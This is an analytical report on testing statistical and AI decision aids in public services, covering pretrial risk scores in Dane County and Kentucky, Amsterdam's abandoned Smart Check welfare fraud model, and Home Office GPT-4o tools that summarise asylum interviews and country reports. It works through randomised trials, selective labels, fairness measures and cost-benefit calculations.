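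Once someone has fixed the goal, "better" has a definite meaning. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that option. One adviser is objectively better than another for that goal if the options it recommends lead to better results on average. People don't always need to agree on the goal. If another plan prevented 300 deaths and closed schools for only two weeks, almost everyone would prefer it to the month-long closure, so an adviser that found such plans would be useful to people with very different values.

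A government could directly measure whether an AI's advice is better than its staff's for decisions it makes often, such as which restaurants to inspect or which jobseekers to offer training. When the two recommend different things, the agency could choose between them at random and compare the results over a few hundred cases, using a measure published in advance. It can't do this for a decision it makes only once, such as whether to close the borders in a new pandemic. In such cases, officials can only examine the AI's reasoning, check its record on the nearest comparable questions, and ask how much worse off they would be if it were wrong.

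## Risk scores for judges deciding on release before trial

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to await trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. The judge weighs that harm against the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

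Judges in large cities make these decisions with little time or information, and most US courts now give them a statistical risk score, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the development of one widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment. Court staff calculate it from nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It does not use race or sex. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

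### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the released defendants, whose behaviour is on record, are not a random sample of all defendants. The term "selective labels" describes this problem, where outcomes are seen only for cases in which a particular decision was made.

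Suppose that a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. An algorithm would also release 700, but not all the same ones:

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 600, of whom 90 were rearrested | 100, of whom 40 were rearrested |
| Judge jailed | 100, outcome unknown | 200, outcome unknown |

The police rearrested 130 of the people the judge released. Of the 700 people the algorithm would release, those rearrested would include the 90 in the first cell and an unknown number of the 100 people only the algorithm would release. If these 100 were rearrested at the same rate as the other 600, they would add 15 rearrests, for a total of 105, or 19% fewer than under the judge. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the algorithm's data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If more than 40 of the 100 would have been rearrested,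 the algorithm is worse than the judge.

Selective labels also make it easier to blame judges for releasing the wrong person than for jailing the wrong person. If a man commits a robbery after his release, the judge may read about it in the newspaper, but nobody can identify the people the judge jailed needlessly.

### The claim that an algorithm could beat judges

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could do better comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They trained an algorithm on the records of several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. To deal with selective labels, they used differences in leniency among judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random.

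Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because chance decides which judge each defendant sees, the two groups of 100 should be similar. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 releases and picks the ten riskiest to jail. The lenient judge released the other 80 too, so researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

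Kleinberg and colleagues' main result comes from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked all defendants by risk and decided whom to release. Crime could fall by up to 24.8% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the number in jail could fall by up to 42.0% with no more crime. For New York, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that state law told judges to focus on. These figures depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges treat irrelevant details of a case as if they were informative.

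One objection is that judges pursue goals the algorithm doesn't measure. A judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may want to avoid jailing disproportionately many Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues tested both goals in simulations. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while jailing a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. The objection still holds for goals they couldn't measure, for example when a judge releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for her children.

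Selective labels can also distort the algorithm itself, since it is trained only on data about people whom judges released. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) showed how to correct for this, again using New York bail cases. The corrected algorithms were more accurate and no longer treated people differently by race when they would have behaved the same way if released.

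The simulated gains come from letting the algorithm decide. But in American courts, a score advises a judge, who may disagree with it, so its effect depends on how the judge uses it.

### The trial in Dane County

Researchers had a chance to measure that effect in Dane County. The county's Community Justice Council wanted a risk score but worried about mixed and possibly unfair results, so it agreed to a randomised trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design and analyses the first year of cases.

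A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the scores for all of them. The judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. Prosecutors couldn't influence which cases got a printout, because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record. So even without the printout, the judge had much of the relevant information, including some that the scores left out.

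The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first year's data cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first arrest in the period. The table gives the results, with differences and 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| | Without score | With score | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
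| Signature bond, women | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 (−2.9 to 12.4) |
| Signature bond, white men | 75.9% | 73.4% | −2.4 (−8.6 to 3.7) |
| Signature bond, non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% | −1.2 (−7.8 to 5.4) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

Every interval includes zero, so each of these differences could be due to chance. The intervals are also several points wide, so they don't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

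The judge did respond to the score, although the overall share of signature bonds hardly moved. A breakdown by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, shows how:

| | Judge set cash bail, without score | Judge set cash bail, with score |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Score recommended signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

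When the judge saw the score, decisions were harsher if it recommended bail and more lenient if it didn't, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Agreement between judge and score rose by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), but the judge still went against the score in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown.

A more detailed analysis by Imai and colleagues suggested that the score made the judge more lenient toward women at all risk levels and stricter toward men at higher risk of violence. This would widen an existing gap, because the judge already set cash bail more often for men than for women of similar risk. They found no clear effect on racial differences among men, and had too few women to test for one among women. They also found hints of harsher decisions for people aged 29 to 35 and more lenient ones for the oldest group. With so many subgroups and outcomes, a few such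 patterns would appear by chance, and they present them only as suggestive.

### Comparing the judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

Equal crime rates in two groups don't show whether the judge made fewer mistakes in one of them. A judge can miss a risk by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or set needless bail by requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count missed risks, but selective labels prevent them from counting needless bail, because they can't observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

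Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in needless bail without counting it. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which shows up in the records as a success, or needless bail. If successes rise by one point, needless bail must therefore fall by one point:

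change in needless bail = −(change in successful signature bonds)

In the first year's data on new crimes, the judge missed risks in 211 of 943 cases without the score (22.38%) and 202 of 948 with it (21.31%), a fall of 1.07 points. Successful signature bonds rose from 494 (52.39%) to 503 (53.06%), so needless bail fell by 0.67 points. Together, these changes amount to 1.74 fewer errors per 100 cases with the score, but the 95% interval for this simple estimate runs from 9.0 fewer errors to 5.5 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the characteristics of each case, also found no significant improvement.

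The same data partly show how the score would do without a judge. In the group without the score, it recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released on a signature bond, so their behaviour is on record. For another 89, the score recommended a signature bond but the judge set bail. Nobody knows how they would have behaved otherwise, but the best and worst cases limit how many errors the score could have made.

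Within these limits, the score alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed new crime. In the 2025 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, the judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't show which is better. For violent crime, the threshold in the 2024 version is 0.35, so the judge is clearly better even if a missed crime is more than twice as bad as needless bail. The score was not clearly better at any weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

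The study also looked at when judges should see the score. The best rule it found would show the score only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high ratings on the other two risks. Compared with never showing the score, this would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Why better advice might not have changed the outcomes

The lab's final results came in January 2024, after two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the score moved judges' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a rating of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But the score made no significant difference to new crimes (28% of cases with the score and 27% without), violent crimes,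 missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high ratings missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

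If the second explanation is right, no adviser could have helped much. The score changed about 60 decisions in every 1,000. If 5% of the people in those cases respond to bail, the score changed the outcome in about three of them, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The measure of errors also fails to account for whether people respond to bail, because it treats bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if bail wouldn't have prevented the crime.

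The trial therefore doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied a more complex algorithm in a different city and simulated changing which defendants were jailed. Defendants can't skip court while in jail. But the trial does show that an accurate forecast is only useful if the decision it informs can change what happens. Dane County might have gained more from helping defendants get to court, for example with reminders or transport, than from a better score, though the trial didn't test this.

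The county had not waited for these results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by its policy manager (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The lab's first interim report came out in August 2020 and the final one four years after the change. A stopping rule, a result fixed in advance that ends a trial or withdraws a system, would have required the county to decide beforehand what to do if the score made no difference. Still, few places have tested a score at all. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey were using this one statewide in January 2024, according to *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024).

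### How judges in Kentucky used their scores

Kentucky has used some form of risk score since 1976. In 2011 it required risk assessments and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still set bail for these defendants but had to explain why, as The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) reports.

The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, but the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. The law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".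 A pilot that ended after the first year would not have detected this decline.

These figures compare the years before and after a change in the law, so other changes at the time may have affected them. They are still more informative than most earlier research. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* notes that both supporters and critics of risk scores had argued their case with virtually no evidence of what happens when courts use the scores.

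The form of the advice also affected judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when a 2011 reform added recommendations based on them. The economist Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores, and found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. One possible reason is that an official recommendation protects judges from blame, as Shulman expects AI advice to protect ministers.

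Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. A score that ignores race can thus still lead to unequal decisions, and testing the score alone for bias would not reveal this.

Judges departed from recommendations in different directions in different places. In Kentucky, judges often set bail where the default was release. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, did the same, departing from officials' release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In Dane County, the judge's decisions made without the score were more lenient than its recommendation more than twice as often as they were harsher. An agency can't predict the direction of these departures from a score's accuracy.

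A high rate of overrides doesn't prove that judges are wrong, because they may have seen something the score missed, or they may want to release fewer people than the policy does. A court can compare the people a judge released with the same number of people chosen using the score. If more of the judge's releases get into trouble, the overrides are making the predictions worse, whatever the right number of releases is. Selective labels complicate this comparison too, so it works best where cases are assigned to strict and lenient judges at random. A court that wants to learn from overrides also needs to record the reason for each. Yet The Intercept reported that nobody in Kentucky oversaw how judges used the scores, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

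### From simple scores to language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the same facts that go into the score and told it to act as a judge in the county, choosing between release and cash bail. They also told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes. Llama 3's decisions were harsher than the real judge's, with more needless bail in every subgroup.

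This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Llama 3 is far less capable than those models, and the researchers used a single prompt that left out the police officer's account and everything the lawyers said. The test also didn't measure how judges would use the model's advice, because no judge saw its answers. A current model given the whole file might predict much better, but the judge reads that file too, so the overlap between them could be high. A language model would also write reasons for its recommendation, and these might persuade the judge more than a number from 1 to 6, whether or not they were sound.

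Some of the findings apply to any kind of adviser. A language model can't reveal how jailed defendants would have behaved, and if bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20, better predictions will not raise that number. But the score is a fixed formula that staff can check by hand, and it gives the same answer every year. A language model, like an AI weather model, would need to be tested again after each update.

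The trial's method is well suited to testing new models. A court could use its old cases to compare a model with its judges, as the researchers did with Llama 3, and reject a poor one before any judge saw its advice. If the model did well, the court could show judges its advice only in even-numbered cases and record what they did with it for long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

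## Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in much this way. Between 2019 and 2023, the city built the model, compared it with its own caseworkers on old applications, tried it on new ones and then dropped it. The city also let outsiders examine the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the main article of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only the totals.

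### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious because the national government had already done great harm with a similar algorithm, which built risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives a figure of over 20,000 families. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. Parents did not know that an algorithm was scoring them and could not see their scores, so they had little chance of correcting a mistake. The scheme became public in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

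Amsterdam had a poor record of its own. Until 2007 it sent inspectors to the home of every welfare applicant, and it once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

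Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation, find errors in a larger share of those it sent, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since they have to repay any excess benefits. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

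The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

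The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. The city admitted that this label was partly subjective. The training data also had a selective labels problem, because nobody knew what investigators would have found in the applications they never examined.

### Four measures of fairness

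Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports how the first version of the model performed on four measures of fairness. An applicant is wrongly flagged if the model recommends investigating an application that did not warrant it.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
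| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

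Equal results on that measure can still leave one group worse off on another. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15 of every 100 applicants in each group. It would then have flagged 38% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation (15 of 40), but 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not (15 of 53). Technical work cannot remove this conflict while the underlying rates differ and the model makes mistakes, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

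### Tests before the pilot

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

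The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before adopting a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model's bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among applicants who had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and a warranted investigation. The model could otherwise have learned that link through inputs such as past addresses.

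On the old applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting increased an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for.

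Before the pilot's results were known, the city stated as fact in the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. At that point, the evidence came only from old applications.

### What the clients' council objected to

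The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. But after several meetings, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, in March 2022 called for the experiment to end.

According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Finally, it thought that processing everyone's data to find fraud was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This last objection is weaker than it looks, since caseworkers already read every application and the model was also meant to find honest mistakes that lead to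 debt.

The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, warned that reweighting could make the model fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The pilot was almost certainly too small to rule this out. Five characteristics with two values each divide applicants into 32 groups. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 per group if the groups were equal in size. The caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people, and at that rate only three or four people in each group would be flagged.

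### The live pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. This time, applicants the model flagged could face a real investigation.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, old applications | About equal | Men |
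| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Its analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the totals behind it, while the platform gives no figures. However, when the city ran the journalists' tests, it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

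The pilot may well have been too small to establish that the model was biased against women. Suppose it screened 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged at a rate about 22% higher than men, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.8 percentage points in women's favour to 5.3 points against them.

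The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening. The register may explain the difference. It describes a procedure in which one employee checked each application the model flagged, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third made the final decision. These checks can protect an applicant from a wrongful refusal, but they don't show whom the caseworkers would have flagged on their own. Without that information, the city had to compare the model's results in 2023 with the caseworkers' results from earlier applications.

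### Why the bias came back

The increase in investigations is the easier failure to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants.

Suppose half of the training cases warranted investigation but only 7% of new applications did, and that scores were accurate probabilities for the training data. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93 adjusts for the lower rate among new applications and gives about 0.096 to 1, a probability of only 9%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

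Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected, since the city had tuned it to applications that were one or two years old, and new applicants may have differed from them. That could explain the new bias against Dutch nationals, but less easily the one against women, because the city had not tried to correct for sex. The caseworkers' habits may also have affected the results, since the live model was biased in the same direction as they were, and city employees judged whether each flagged application warranted investigation. Chance may have contributed too. The model's transparency did not settle the question, because staff could see how each input affected a score but not whether the old investigations were a good guide to new applicants.

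### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a model with so much bias. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The council backed the alderman on 17 April 2024.

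The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, the system would have paid for itself in less than three months, so cost was not a strong reason to stop. The €500,000 figure is uncertain, though, because existing teams did much of the work.

Amsterdam came closer to a stopping rule than Dane County, which adopted its risk score permanently before the trial's results were available. The team knew from the start that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, and an elected politician enforced that condition. But the city required certainty that the model did not discriminate, which no pilot can provide. A more useful rule would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups, the number of cases needed to measure it, and how the model had to compare with the caseworkers. The team could then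 have known in advance whether a pilot of 1,600 applications was large enough.

### Did the evaluation work, or should the project never have begun?

Supporters of the project can argue that the evaluation succeeded, because the city tested a promising idea, found that it did not work and stopped within months, before it could harm many people. In the childcare benefits scandal, false accusations continued for six years. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had liked that the city was willing to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must.

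Critics reply that the city should have listened to the people it planned to screen. De Zwart acknowledges that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, including a human rights assessment, but says it still pursued what he considers "fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker would have preferred to discuss first which kinds of profiling are justified. She also recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, such as on more staff to contact residents in person. In *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), a briefing from the month after the alderman's decision, Amnesty International argued that people in the Netherlands still had too little protection from discriminatory risk profiles.

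A right of appeal may not overcome such opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The evaluation found the faults, but the city could have found many of them without putting applicants at risk. It had already tested the first version with no consequences for anyone. If it had tested the reweighted version the same way on new applications, alongside the caseworkers, it would probably have seen that the model flagged too many people and that the bias had changed direction. The city could also have started with a use where mistakes do less damage. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it, where a false positive might only mean that someone receives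 an unnecessary letter.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He thought it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems.

### Were caseworkers held to the same test?

Amsterdam measured bias in both its caseworkers and its model, but only the model could be dropped because of the result. When the pilot ended, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so.

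In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local court of audit written a month before the alderman's decision, the city executive agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to find as bias in an algorithm. Complaints don't reveal much of this human bias. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people, but did not sort them by type. It had recorded only four since 2020 that mentioned discrimination.

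These figures come from Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council written in about mid-2024. According to the letter, the city cannot prevent bias entirely because every person has some, but a second employee checks each decision on an application. This check may catch individual mistakes, but it will not catch a bias that both employees share.

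The letter also announces a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's cases contain errors, including cases that caseworkers would have let through. They would also provide less biased data for training or testing any future model. But investigators would have to bother some people whom nobody suspects. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

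## AI summaries for British asylum caseworkers and policy teams

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has given its caseworkers two AI tools that write text instead of giving a score or a recommendation. This makes them harder to check than Smart Check, whose scores Amsterdam could compare with its caseworkers' judgements. Anyone looking for mistakes has to know what the text should have contained.

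### Where the two tools enter a decision

An asylum claim depends heavily on an interview, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short document that helps the caseworker learn or recall the case before deciding it. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat window where a caseworker can ask, for example, how a country treats a religious minority. It finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country reports. Caseworkers use it before the interview and again when they write the decision, but they still have to open the full report.

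*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools.

An interview summary should contain nothing that isn't in the transcript, so it gives no new information to a caseworker who reads the whole transcript. It can still save time or draw attention to something a tired reader missed. But if the caseworker skims the transcript because the summary seems sufficient, the person making the decision may never learn a fact that the summary left out.

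### What the 2025 evaluation measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots in which some caseworkers used a tool and others worked as usual.

| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
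| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The Home Office chose offices that were available, and caseworkers recorded their own times. The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the comparison group's review time per transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

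Specialists read every summary before caseworkers did, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool without its worst output, and the 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time. Even after this filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, although 77% found they helped them understand a case quickly. Some complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

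Users of the search tool reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country reports accurately, and 5% were not.

The Home Office's check on the quality of decisions could reveal little. Reviewers examined a sample and upheld a similar share of decisions made with and without each tool, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample's size or any appeal outcomes. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but people who rely too much on a tool may not notice.

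The borders inspector's report *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) gives an idea of how often caseworkers make mistakes. Home Office reviewers scored 3,040 decisions in the year to October 2025. They found 54% satisfactory and 40% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome. The remaining 6% had an outcome that was probably wrong, or a serious error in an area such as safeguarding. Suppose 6% of the decisions in the summary pilot also had errors this serious. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been more than five percentage points. The pilot could easily have missed an increase from 6% to 10%.

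### Minutes saved against wrong decisions

The summaries are worth using if the time they save outweighs the harm from any wrong decisions they cause. The following calculation uses the pilot's figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere.

In 1,000 cases, saving 23 minutes each frees 383 hours. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, that is worth £11,500. At the pilot's error rate, 90 of the 1,000 summaries are faulty. Most faults won't matter, so suppose that one faulty summary in ten would reverse the decision if nobody noticed the fault. That leaves nine dangerous summaries. Let *c* be the chance that the caseworker catches such a fault, and *L* the cost of a wrong decision. Then

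net benefit per 1,000 cases = £11,500 − 9 × (1 − *c*) × *L*

| Chance of catching a fault | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases | Net benefit if each costs £5,000 | If each costs £20,000 | If each costs £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | −£11,000 | −£78,500 | −£888,500 |
| 90% | 0.9 | +£7,000 | −£6,500 | −£168,500 |
| 99% | 0.09 | +£11,050 | +£9,700 | −£6,500 |

The tool could be well worth using or a serious mistake, depending on *c* and *L*. The pilot didn't measure either value or record how many faults were serious enough to reverse a decision. If two in ten were that serious rather than one in ten, the harm would double.

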